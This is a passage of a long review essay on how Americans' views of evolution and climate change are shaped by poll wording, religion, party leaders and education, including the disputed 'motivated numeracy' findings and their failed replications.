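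When Pew asked two separate questions, 66% of white evangelical Protestants said humans had always existed in their present form, but when it asked a single question, 62% said humans had evolved. Among Black Protestants, the share rejecting evolution was 59% with two questions and 27% with one. For the whole public, Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey exposes Americans’ complicated views on evolution and religion* (2019) puts that share at nearly a third with two questions and 18% with one. Because Pew assigned the versions at random, the wording must have caused nearly all of the difference.

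The most likely explanation is that the two-question version makes religious people accept or reject evolution before they can mention God. Some reject it because accepting it sounds like denying God, but they accept it when they can affirm both. Kahan's "according to the theory of evolution" wording also changes religious people's answers, but it asks what the theory says, whereas Pew still asked people what they believed. Perhaps one in seven American adults has no settled position on evolution and answers differently depending on the format. A poll that leaves God out of the first question counts many of these people as opponents of evolution.

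This makes any single figure for "the share of Americans who reject evolution" rather unreliable, but trends can still be informative if the pollster keeps the wording the same, as Miller's team and Gallup both did. Pew changed its question between its 2014 and 2023–24 religion surveys, and warns against comparing the two results.

### Why the parties could move apart while acceptance rose

In 2019, 34% of conservative Republicans and 83% of liberal Democrats accepted evolution. This 49-point difference overstates the party gap because it leaves out moderates in both parties. Still, Miller thought creationist beliefs were becoming more politicized, and cited a widening gap between the parties. The usual evidence for that widening comes from Pew. In 2009, 54% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats said humans had evolved, and by 2013 the gap had grown from 10 points to 24.

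Acceptance of evolution can rise while the parties divide further over it, even if no argument about fossils persuades anyone. In a hypothetical country with two parties of equal size, 32% of fundamentalists and 91% of everyone else accept evolution, which are the 2019 rates for the two ends of Miller's scale. Half the population is fundamentalist, split evenly between the parties, so about 62% of each party accepts evolution. If fundamentalists shrink to 40% of the population and three-quarters of them gather in one party, with the parties still equal in size, national acceptance rises to 67%. Acceptance is then 56% in that party and 79% in the other, a gap of about 24 points.

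Some sorting of the parties by religion has clearly happened in the United States. *Evolution Denial Survey* reports that the link between party and views on evolution in Miller's data disappears once fundamentalism is taken into account, because most fundamentalists are Republicans.

But sorting doesn't easily explain the sudden change between 2009 and 2013. Religion News Service's *GOP now the anti-evolution party* reports that Republicans accepted evolution by 54% to 39% in 2009 but rejected it by 48% to 43% in 2013. Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ views on evolution* found little sign that different people were now calling themselves Republicans. White evangelicals had gone from 35% of the party to 37%, and weekly churchgoers from 47% to 51%, which is within the margin of error. The drop came mostly from less religious Republicans. Acceptance fell from 71% to 57% among those who attended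 services monthly or less, but only from 36% to 31% among weekly churchgoers.

Mayer (2014), in *More about the Pew poll on evolution acceptance*, took this as possible support for the view, put forward by Paul Krugman and others, that creationism was becoming a sign of party loyalty. On this view, devout Republicans already rejected evolution for religious reasons, and the rest were now following their party. If so, this would be identity-protective cognition in people with no strong religious stake in the question. Alternatively, less religious Republicans who accepted evolution may have left the party and been replaced by people who rejected it. Pew surveyed different people each time, so its data could not rule this out.

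Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, doubted that there was much to explain. He had first suspected an error in Pew's arithmetic, and was wrong about that, but Pew's fuller figures gave him a better argument. The share of Republicans who believed in evolution through natural processes had gone only from 23% to 21%. Nearly all of the 11-point fall was therefore among Republicans who accepted evolution but did not choose the natural explanation, mostly people who thought God had guided it. (Only 37% of Democrats chose the natural explanation in 2013.)

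These are the people whose answers depend most on how a pollster asks, and Pew had changed the questions that came just before the one on evolution. In 2009 they were about the benefits of scientific research, and in 2013 they were about religion. Pew's analysts acknowledged that this might have affected Republicans more than Democrats. Gallup's polls show no jump. In a note above Mayer's post, Jerry Coyne points out that 60% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats were already creationists in Gallup's 2008 poll. In 2012, the figures were 58% and 41%, according to TheBlaze's *Nearly Half of Americans Believe in Creationism Over Evolution* (2012). Good Authority's *No, there's no good evidence that Republicans are becoming more partisan* quotes Kahan calling the party division on evolution "old old old old news." On this evidence, he was probably right about those four years.

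The party gap appears to have changed little between 2012 and 2026. Gallup found in 2012 that 58% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats were creationists, a gap of 17 points. Research Co. found 50% and 33% in 2026, also a gap of 17 points. The two pollsters used different methods, so their results don't establish a trend, but they fit a slow decline of creationism in both parties better than a growing split. They also fit Tesler's finding that political leaders have had little to do with conservatives' rejection of evolution.

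Age now divides Americans on evolution more than party does. In the same poll, 63% of adults under 35 said humans had evolved, compared with 30% of those 55 and over. The parties differ even less on teaching creationism. After the court rulings, 63% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats told Research Co. that it should definitely or probably be part of their state's school curriculum.

### What teachers can change

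Students can learn the theory of evolution without coming to believe it, so a high school biology class may not change their opinions, even if those opinions don't settle until the years after high school. Lawson and Worsnop, in *Learning About Evolution and Rejecting a Belief in Special Creation* (1992), tested high school biology students before and after lessons on evolution. Learning the theory did not reliably lead students to believe it, and the most religious students were the least likely to change their minds. Whether this is a failure depends on what a biology class is for. A student who can explain natural selection and still rejects it has learned the material, but many biologists worry that such a student won't use it outside the classroom.

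Two biology education researchers, Elizabeth Barnes and Sara Brownell, have spent about a decade on a different approach. They think the main obstacle is the belief that a person can't accept evolution and keep their faith, so teachers should address that belief directly. An early study, *Impact of a Short Evolution Module on Students' Perceived Conflict* (Barnes, Elser and Brownell, 2017), described a two-week college unit on how religion and evolution could be compatible. It examined whether students saw a conflict, not whether they accepted evolution. Someone may decide that other Christians can accept common descent and still not accept it personally.

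A much larger study, *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education* (Aini, Supriya and colleagues, 2024), measured acceptance itself. The team, which included Barnes and Brownell, surveyed 6,719 students in 55 introductory college biology courses in 14 states, before and after they studied evolution. The researchers did not tell instructors how to teach. Afterward, they asked students how much they agreed that the instructor had given examples of religious people and scientists who accept evolution, and that the instructor had let students make up their own minds.

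The analysis compared students who had started with similar acceptance and understanding of evolution, and adjusted for gender, race, course, and whether they were majoring in biology. Examples of religious people who accept evolution made a measurable difference only for highly religious Christians, about 16% of the sample. For each one-unit increase in how strongly these students reported such examples, their final acceptance of human evolution was 0.04 points higher. (The unit is a logit, which comes from a statistical rescaling of the survey answers.) Leaving the decision to students was associated with a gain of 0.08 points per unit among both religious and nonreligious students.

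These effects are small. A devout Christian who scored three units higher than an otherwise similar classmate on noticing religious examples would finish about 0.12 points higher on acceptance, and the original questions ran from 1 to 5. It makes sense that devout Christians were the ones who responded, because a religious biologist is an unexpected messenger mainly to people who share the religion. In the courses where the researchers could check, the religious examples were all Christian.

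It is less clear that the teaching caused the gains. The study did not assign students to different kinds of instruction, and the same students reported both what the instructor did and what they believed. A student who was coming to accept evolution might well remember the instructor as more respectful. The researchers compared students' reports with recordings and course materials from six instructors and found 92.3% agreement on whether most of a class had noticed a practice, but the main results depend on differences between individual students. About 44% of students completed both surveys, and the instructors were volunteers. Aini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it will now be "difficult for evolution instructors to justify excluding these practices," which is more than this study design can support. They also call for experiments that randomly assign students to lessons differing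 in only one respect.

Other researchers, cited by Aini and colleagues, prefer to avoid the religious controversy and focus on helping students understand evolution. Many instructors seem to agree, or are uncomfortable addressing the controversy. Only about a quarter of biologists have a religious affiliation, while most of their students do, and professors at secular universities have often told researchers that they were unwilling to address religion when teaching evolution. The RISE Center announced a review by Barnes and Brownell subtitled *10 Years of Research on Conflict-Reducing Practices—and Resistance to Them*.

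Against that resistance, the practices require very little effort, and the study found no group of students that they seemed to put off. But the students had chosen to take college biology, so the results are little evidence about older churchgoers who will never attend a lecture on evolution. The last survey also came right after the lessons, so it can't show whether students who had begun to accept evolution still did a year later, back among family and friends who didn't.

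## How climate change became a party question, 1988 to 2026

When most Americans first heard of climate change, Democratic and Republican voters responded to it in the same way, according to Megan Mullin, a Duke University political scientist who reviewed 25 years of opinion research with Patrick Egan and discussed it with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on the environment, but that gap had closed by the end of the 1980s.

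Gallup has asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The figures below come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and, for March 2026, from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats saying yes | Republicans saying yes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
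| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

More than half of the growth in the gap between the parties came from Democrats becoming more convinced, which is easy to forget because most researchers study why Republicans doubt.

The share of Americans who attribute warming to human activity hardly changed between 2001 and 2026, going from 61% to 64%. Over the same years it rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans. Sorting, in which people move to the party that fits their views, probably explains some of this, but it is usually slow, and the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell by 13 points in the two years after 2008.

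Polls differ on whether Republicans are still becoming more doubtful that humans are causing global warming. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Republicans who attribute warming to human activity fell from 43% in 2016, an unusually high year, to 28% in 2026. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports almost no change in Pew's surveys, from 20% in 2016 to 21% in 2026. (Pew's figures are lower for both parties, partly because people can answer that they aren't sure or that there is no solid evidence of warming.) The party gap in Pew's 2026 survey was 54 points, and it has been at least 46 in every survey since 2016.

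### Alliances and lost votes, 1988 to 1997

Conservative leaders helped start international climate policy. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes their role. Ronald Reagan called the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a "monumental achievement," and the Senate ratified it unanimously. His administration was a main architect of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarizes climate science. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher became the first head of government to speak about climate change at the UN. Three years later, under George H. W. Bush, the Senate approved the UN's climate convention without recording individual votes.

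Meanwhile, environmentalists and climate scientists were forming an alliance with Democrats. Al Gore had studied under Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to work on global warming, and as a young congressman led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. In the summer of 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen said he was 99 percent certain that warming had arrived. Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few rebuked him publicly. Environmental groups made warming one of their main causes because many of their older aims, such as saving forests and conserving energy, would also reduce carbon dioxide. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, argued that acting on warming would be good policy even if the theory was wrong. He may have been right about energy conservation, but remarks like that made it easy to suspect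 that the science was a pretext.

Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, and the Sierra Club and other environmental groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed them. In 1993 the new administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax was badly designed as a climate measure, because it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon dioxide, but not wind or solar. Each exemption for one industry encouraged others to ask for their own, and Congress ended up with a small gasoline tax instead. Democrats who had supported the BTU tax suffered for it in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. Other issues mattered too, including a ban on assault weapons, but Republicans had seen that opposing an energy tax could help them win.

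Industry had begun its own campaign in 1989, when fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition. The coalition spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. The Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published its first skeptical work on climate in 1991, but most other conservative think tanks took no public position until about 1996. After the 1994 election, congressional committees invited roughly as many skeptics as mainstream climate scientists to testify, and journalists began to cover the subject as an open debate.

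Before the 1997 summit in Kyoto, Japan, the Senate unanimously resolved to reject any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto to save the failing negotiations, and the resulting protocol limited emissions only from rich countries. Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it. The administration had spent the fall before the summit trying to build public support, while conservative think tanks greatly increased their output. In surveys after the debate, more people had heard of climate change than before it, but overall support for acting on it was the same. Within a few months, strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

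### From *An Inconvenient Truth* to the second Trump administration

George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, won an Academy Award, and helped him win a share of the Nobel Peace Prize. The film didn't change public opinion overall. A Big Think post on Gallup's next Earth Day survey described "Two Americas," with Democrats more worried than a year earlier and the overwhelming majority of Republicans unmoved.

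Prominent Republicans still supported climate policy in those years. Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, introduced a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits. Senator John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential nominee, had co-sponsored a bill to create a similar national system. According to a law-review history by Jaffe (2018), leading Republicans and Democrats stopped agreeing on climate research after 2008.

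Almost all Republican leaders then turned against climate legislation. According to Dunlap and colleagues, groups in the conservative Tea Party movement turned anger at Barack Obama into opposition to his party's climate bill. One of these groups, Americans for Prosperity, was backed by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch. The House passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on environmental votes. Its scores differed only modestly between the parties in 1970, but by 2015 Republicans were voting against its positions almost unanimously.

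Federal policy has since reversed each time the presidency changed parties. The second Trump administration withdrew from international climate agreements, weakened limits on power plants, and revoked the 2009 finding that gave the government its legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. In Gallup's 2026 poll, only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, the lowest share on record. Some 71% of Republicans thought the news exaggerated it, compared with 3% of Democrats.

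### Who divided the public

One explanation is that organized interests manufactured doubt. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made this case in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which follows a few physicists, prominent since the Cold War, who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain and the ozone hole before disputing global warming. In their account, the physicists were driven largely by a dislike of regulation. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright describe a wider network of fossil fuel companies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks and media, bloggers and a small number of contrarian scientists. The most common claims they found in the think tanks' publications were that the evidence was uncertain and that action would harm the economy.

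Nobody seriously disputes that this campaign existed, but its effect on the public is harder to establish. The gap between the parties on whether warming had begun was only 4 points in 1997, six years after the Marshall Institute's first publication. It kept growing after the Global Climate Coalition disbanded, and after the mainstream press stopped giving skeptics equal treatment in about 2003. Dunlap and colleagues point out that organized denial surged in 2009, just as Republicans were becoming more doubtful. But a deep recession was also under way, and the share of Democrats who thought warming had begun fell by 8 points that year too. A campaign to spread doubt also can't explain why Democrats became much more convinced over the whole period.

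The campaign could still have influenced voters indirectly, by giving politicians arguments, witnesses for hearings and campaign money, and by threatening to fund their rivals. In that case it would be an earlier step in the process political scientists study when they look at party leaders. Heninger isn't sure whether the think tanks led Republican congressmen or followed them.

Political leaders clearly influence their own voters. Van Boven and Sherman (2021), in *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy*, review experiments in which Democrats and Republicans each liked a climate policy better when their own party's politicians proposed it. One experiment used Washington State's 2016 carbon tax initiative. It had supporters and opponents among politicians on both the left and the right, so the researchers could truthfully present it as either party's idea. Democrats and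 Republicans differed more when told of Democratic support and Republican opposition than when told the reverse. These experiments measured opinions of policies, though, and a voter might change their mind about a tax without changing their beliefs about climate change.

A study of countries outside the United States also fits the idea that politicians lead public opinion. In *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026) asked 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that humans are causing climate change. Left-leaning politicians averaged 6.21 and left-leaning citizens 5.46, while right-leaning politicians averaged 4.53 and right-leaning citizens 4.89. If voters were driving the polarization, we would expect politicians to be less divided than voters, but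 they were more divided. This doesn't settle who influenced whom, because people with strong opinions may be more likely to run for office.

Republican leaders alone don't easily explain the American timeline. The party gap had already reached 34 points by 2008, the year Republicans nominated John McCain, who had co-sponsored a climate bill. His record on climate conflicted with Bush's, so Republican voters were hearing mixed signals from their own side but a consistent one from Gore.

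Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party cues in the news* that many Republicans were reacting against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track possible causes in news coverage, including messages from each party's politicians. Skepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with these messages, especially the Democratic ones. Because two trends can move together by coincidence, they also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans recruited online saw party cues on climate. The results again suggested that the other party's cues were important.

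This is good evidence that backlash is real, but weaker evidence that it was the main cause. Democratic politicians probably talk about climate most when it is already in the news for other reasons, which makes their influence hard to isolate. The experiment avoids that problem, but it can measure only an immediate reaction, and its online volunteers were not representative of the country.

Van Boven and Sherman's review suggests how leaders of both parties could matter at once. In the experiments it covers, people's support for a policy depended more on what they thought their own party's voters wanted than on what they thought the other party's did. But people who hear that liberal politicians support something tend to assume that conservatives oppose it. A Republican who saw Gore's film might therefore have learned what Republicans were supposed to think without hearing from any Republican.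 As of 2021, nobody had cleanly separated the influence of one party's leaders from that of the other's.

The same difficulty arises with the Green New Deal, a package of climate and economic proposals. Its components had support in both parties when researchers began tracking opinion in 2018. As Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other prominent Democrats promoted it, Republican opposition grew, especially among people who watched Fox News. These viewers could have been reacting to Ocasio-Cortez or to what Fox's hosts said about her.

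Mullin offers another reason for Republican doubt, which is that people who dislike the solution to a problem become less willing to believe in the problem. Taxes, regulation and international treaties are all things that conservatives tend to oppose. This probably matters, and the BTU tax and Kyoto gave them plenty to dislike. But Reagan's party had accepted a treaty regulating industry to protect the ozone layer, so the dislike was not automatic. (Replacing those chemicals was also far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.)

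Politicians in both parties probably caused most of the partisan division over climate change after 1997, while industry and think tanks supplied one side with arguments and money.

### Two routes to polarization

Michael Tesler's comparison of climate change with evolution is the best evidence that politicians mattered so much. Conservatives who follow the news closely hear political leaders most often, and Tesler found that they are more likely than other conservatives to doubt global warming but no more likely to doubt evolution. *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, shows some of his early results, which used education instead of news consumption. Well-educated conservatives were less likely than other conservatives to accept the scientific consensus on warming, but education made very little difference to conservatives' views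 on evolution.

A simple correlation could also arise because the conservatives who follow politics are the most stubborn, and would reject climate science whatever their leaders told them. Tesler therefore looked at what happened when the leaders' messages were different.

In the 1990s, before news coverage presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. This is evidence against the idea that attentive conservatives are naturally hostile to climate science, because they were already following the news and it was the coverage that later changed.

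Tesler then compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both more doubt about climate change among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. Leaders in the other countries were less divided on the issue, so people who followed politics there heard less disagreement from them.

Tesler ran an experiment within a national survey, which suggested that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution. The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) drew a similar lesson about climate from two online experiments and concluded that more Republicans in Congress would have to speak up. Members of Congress have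 had little reason to do so, because they answer to the activists and donors who care most about the issue.

A scientific question can become a test of identity in at least two ways. Politicians can take opposite sides, and their followers learn the positions from the news. Or the finding can conflict with a religious commitment that people acquire from their families and churches, in which case politicians add little. American rejection of evolution persisted even as the party associated with it changed from Bryan's Democrats to today's Republicans.

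Division led by politicians can develop within a decade or two, starting with the people who follow politics most closely. It could in principle shrink if leaders changed their positions, but after thirty years many voters hold their climate views independently of party leaders and might abandon one who switched. Division rooted in religion is older and changes slowly, mostly as one generation replaces another, and a senator's endorsement is unlikely to reduce it much.

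Real disputes can mix the two. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, a forum critique of Heninger's longer report, asks whether a broader hostility to science in Republican politics, of which intelligent design was one example, also contributed to the climate divide. This is plausible, because a churchgoer who already distrusted biologists would have had less reason to defer to climate scientists, even if a politician had to raise the subject first.

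### Whether it had to happen

Heninger argues that none of this was inevitable. The Republican Party already wanted smaller government and lower taxes in the 1980s, when it supported environmental treaties, so its ideology can't explain why it changed its position in the 1990s. Heninger attributes the change to particular decisions. Environmentalists allied themselves with Gore and never seriously looked for a rising Republican of similar prominence. Fossil fuel companies found partners in conservative think tanks, most of which were still neutral on climate in the mid-1990s and might have listened to the other side. Democrats then proposed a poorly designed tax and signed a treaty that the Senate had already rejected in principle.

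A 2021 Pew survey asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived to reduce the effects of climate change. Left and right did not differ significantly in seven of them, including France and South Korea, though the parties in those two countries are bitterly divided over much else. The American difference was almost twice as large as any other. Heninger also cites Britain's Conservatives, who had continued to support environmental policy. That example is weaker now, because the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the country's main climate law.

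But some left-right difference exists in most places where researchers have looked. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a study covering 60 countries, found a modest gap in belief in climate change, with liberals scoring 80.7 out of 100 and conservatives 74.2. Kotz and colleagues found that right-leaning people were more doubtful in every country they studied. Former Communist countries in Europe once looked like an exception, but *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, a study of religion and climate distress, notes that the evidence dates from 2008 and that Polish data from 2017 show conservatives less supportive of environmental action. Climate change appeals less to the right almost everywhere, most likely because of the taxes and regulation it seems to require. Heninger's case is therefore much stronger for the size of the American gap than for its existence.

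The forum critique is harsher, and its author would have recommended that an academic conference reject the report. The author objects that the failed policies may have been reasonable gambles, and that Heninger concentrates on how polarization began and says too little about why it continued. The second objection seems more serious. By the mid-2000s environmentalists had prominent Republican allies in McCain and Schwarzenegger, but the gap kept widening. Perhaps these allies came ten years too late, but we can't test whether a Republican counterpart to Gore in 1988 would have made a difference.

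Republican opinion is also less uniform than the national gap suggests. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans under 30, 48% think the federal government is doing too little about it, compared with 21% of those 50 and over. A similar age gap came before the long rise in acceptance of evolution. But younger Republicans are still far less likely than Democrats of any age to think humans are causing the warming, and nobody knows whether they will keep their views as they get older.

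## Whether better reasoning narrows or widens the divide

Dan Kahan argues that on questions that mark group identity, people who reason well end up further apart than people who reason badly. If he is right, better science education may not narrow the divisions over evolution and climate change, as it would if people disagreed mainly because some of them didn't understand the evidence. He supports his claim with a pattern in surveys, an experiment and a theory about the cause, which people often cite together. The survey pattern has held up well, the experiment mostly has not, and the theory is one of several that fit the evidence.

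### Why it can make sense to be wrong

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that on most questions, people who understand more science generally make better use of it. But when a belief comes to mark membership of a group, a person has reason to care about fitting in as well as being right.

One person's mistake about the climate does the planet no harm, but breaking with friends over the issue can hurt that person. So it makes sense for a rancher in a conservative county to accept evidence that fits what the neighbors believe and find fault with the rest. This is identity-protective cognition, which Kahan and colleagues think of as a kind of psychological self-defense that nobody has to decide to use. But everyone has the same incentive, and if they all follow it, the country can't agree about a danger that threatens all of them,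 much as herders who each add one more cow can ruin a shared pasture.

This argument explains what people say better than what they believe. The rancher could accept the science privately and keep quiet. People may find it hard or unpleasant to pretend for years, but the incentives alone don't show that anyone's beliefs will change.

The theory's most surprising implication is that the gap between groups should be widest among the people who reason best. Kahan and colleagues concede that anyone can work out what their own group thinks, whatever their grasp of science. But it takes skill to explain away complicated evidence or to find support in it for the group's position.

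### What survey answers measure

To test this, Kahan gave a national sample of 2,000 Americans an 18-question test of science comprehension, which mixed basic facts with problems in probability and logic. On a good test question, people with higher overall scores are more likely to answer correctly, whatever group they belong to. The statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals fails this check. Among more religious people, the chance of agreeing with it is about 30% at an average score and falls slightly as scores rise.

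One of the hardest questions on the test is how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. An average person has almost no chance of getting it right, while someone who scores in about the top 2% has a 70% chance. But a religious person who scores that high has only about a 25% chance of agreeing that humans evolved.

When a test statement about evolution begins "According to the theory of evolution," religious people's answers match everyone else's, and only people who do very badly on the whole test tend to get it wrong. So religious Americans mostly know what the theory says. Believing the theory is also a poor sign of understanding it. Kahan cites several studies in which people who believed in evolution answered questions about natural selection no better than those who didn't, and classroom studies have found that students can learn the theory without accepting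 it.

Kahan asked whether the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. The percentages below are each person's chance of saying yes, as predicted by a statistical model.

| Science comprehension | Liberal Democrat | Conservative Republican | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| One standard deviation higher (ahead of about 84% of people) | 90% | 15% | 75 points |

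(Versions of the paper put the last conservative figure at 13% or 15%.) The gap grows by 15 points, or a quarter. Ten points come from liberals moving toward the scientists' view and only five from conservatives moving away from it. Science knowledge does polarize people, as summaries of this work often say, but on the left it also goes with being right more often. Odds may be a fairer measure than percentages, which can't rise above 100. At an average score, the liberal's odds of accepting human-caused warming are 16 times the conservative's, and at the higher score they are 51 times the conservative's.

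Kahan then tried to repeat the evolution result with a second test, in which most questions began "Climate scientists believe that." Conservative Republicans were as likely as liberal Democrats to know that scientists blame carbon dioxide for rising temperatures. People who accepted human-caused warming scored no better overall than people who rejected it.

The answers to individual questions make this result less impressive. Most people, on the left and the right, said yes to nearly any harm that Kahan attributed to climate scientists, including false ones. Only about one person in five with an average score knew that scientists do not expect carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to reduce photosynthesis. Fewer than one in ten knew that melting the floating ice at the North Pole would not raise sea levels. So both sides mainly know that climate scientists are worried. The total scores are also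 equal partly because Kahan balanced true harms against false ones, so someone who said yes to everything would score about the same as someone who said no to everything. The carbon dioxide question is better evidence, because this balancing could not have produced the agreement on it.

### Whether the gap widens in other surveys

The widening gap also appears in data that Kahan didn't collect. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a long-running national study. They measured education by highest degree, by whether a person had taken science in both high school and college, and by score on a science literacy test (0 to 11). They then tested whether liberals and conservatives were further apart at higher levels of each measure.

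The political gap over stem cell research, the big bang and human evolution was wider among people with higher degrees. The gap over climate change did not clearly vary with degrees, but it was wider among people who had taken more science courses or had higher science literacy. The gap over genetically modified food and nanotechnology did not widen with any of these measures.

Some of these results are stronger than others. The evolution analysis covered 2,058 people, but the climate analysis covered only 141. The climate question also asked people how concerned they were, assuming climate change was happening, so it measured concern rather than factual belief. On evolution, greater science literacy went with a clearly wider gap between political liberals and conservatives, but not between religious liberals and fundamentalists. This doesn't fit neatly with Kahan's own evolution results,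 which are about religion.

McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook examined a range of supposedly controversial scientific issues and found very little partisan disagreement on most of them. People who reasoned better generally held more pro-science beliefs. Kahan could accept both findings, since he thinks that polarized questions are rare and that good reasoners do well on all the others. But the findings mean that the widening gap is an exception to how education usually works, and a poor reason to give up on teaching science.

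Surveys like these can't show that education causes the division, because people who stay in school longer differ from those who don't in many other ways. Drummond and Fischhoff call the question open.

### The skin cream experiment

An experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers randomly assign the evidence each person sees. In 2013, Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some people were told it had tested a new cream for skin rashes, and others that it had compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One version of the gun results had the numbers below, though participants did not see the percentages.

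| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime increased in a larger share of the cities without a ban, so the correct answer is that the ban went with less crime. At a glance, the ban seems to have raised crime, because 223 is by far the largest number. The researchers could reverse the correct answer by swapping the column labels. Everyone therefore had equally difficult arithmetic to do, and the only difference was whether the correct answer suited their politics.

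Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a willingness to use it. More numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, numeracy helped only when the correct answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people were using their ability selectively, accepting a first impression they liked and checking the ratios if they disliked it. This became known as "motivated numeracy."

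Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* that they had failed to replicate Kahan's effect. They found that people tended to read data in their own side's favor, but did not find that more numerate people did this more. Kahan objected in emails that a statistics blog later printed as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He wrote that the new study differed from the original in size and in the kind of people it sampled. He also wrote that Ballarini and Sloman had told him privately that their study "clearly" didn't justify claiming a failed replication, yet had left that claim in print. He and Ellen Peters later argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers might miss the effect, and that only a large, representative sample of Americans could be expected to show it.

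This objection was reasonable but has become harder to defend. Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias. By 2023, one independent team, in Australia, had reproduced the effect. Six papers had reported failing to reproduce it, and three, including the 2021 paper, had reported mixed results.

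*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) gives that count. The three researchers also designed their own study to meet Kahan's objection. They used a panel of Americans recruited by random sampling, which one of the original researchers agreed beforehand was representative enough. Their sample of 2,355 people was about twice the size of the original study's. Each person saw a table about one of five political topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes), with the same numbers as in Kahan's experiment.

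People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy also improved accuracy, but by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of Kahan's original study, people with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for more numerate people, which is the opposite of the pattern Kahan found. On taxes, the difference was in the same direction as Kahan's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a couple of stray results are likely when testing five topics.

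This is better evidence than the original experiment. Skill with numbers probably doesn't make political bias worse in general. But the bias itself is real, and the studies that failed to find motivated numeracy often still found the bias. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* reports that in earlier experiments, people on both the left and the right interpreted the same scientific data to suit their politics.

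Newer studies haven't supported the original claim. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the skin cream and gun problems to 1,000 online workers and again found no reliable effect of numeracy on political bias. Half the participants saw the numbers as shaded lines instead of a table, which raised accuracy from 43% to 56% and helped about equally on both topics. Another study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, found that more numerate people were less biased overall, but numeracy had no clear effect on how far their bias favored their own attitudes.

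Some researchers still think the effect may exist under narrower conditions. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* suggests that it may require an especially complex and divisive topic, such as climate change. That may be so, but gun control is among the most divisive topics in America, and the effect hasn't reliably appeared there. A footnote in the philosophical article *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science "hardly settled at present," which is fair, though most of the recent evidence is against the effect.

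### How the gap could widen without motivated reasoning

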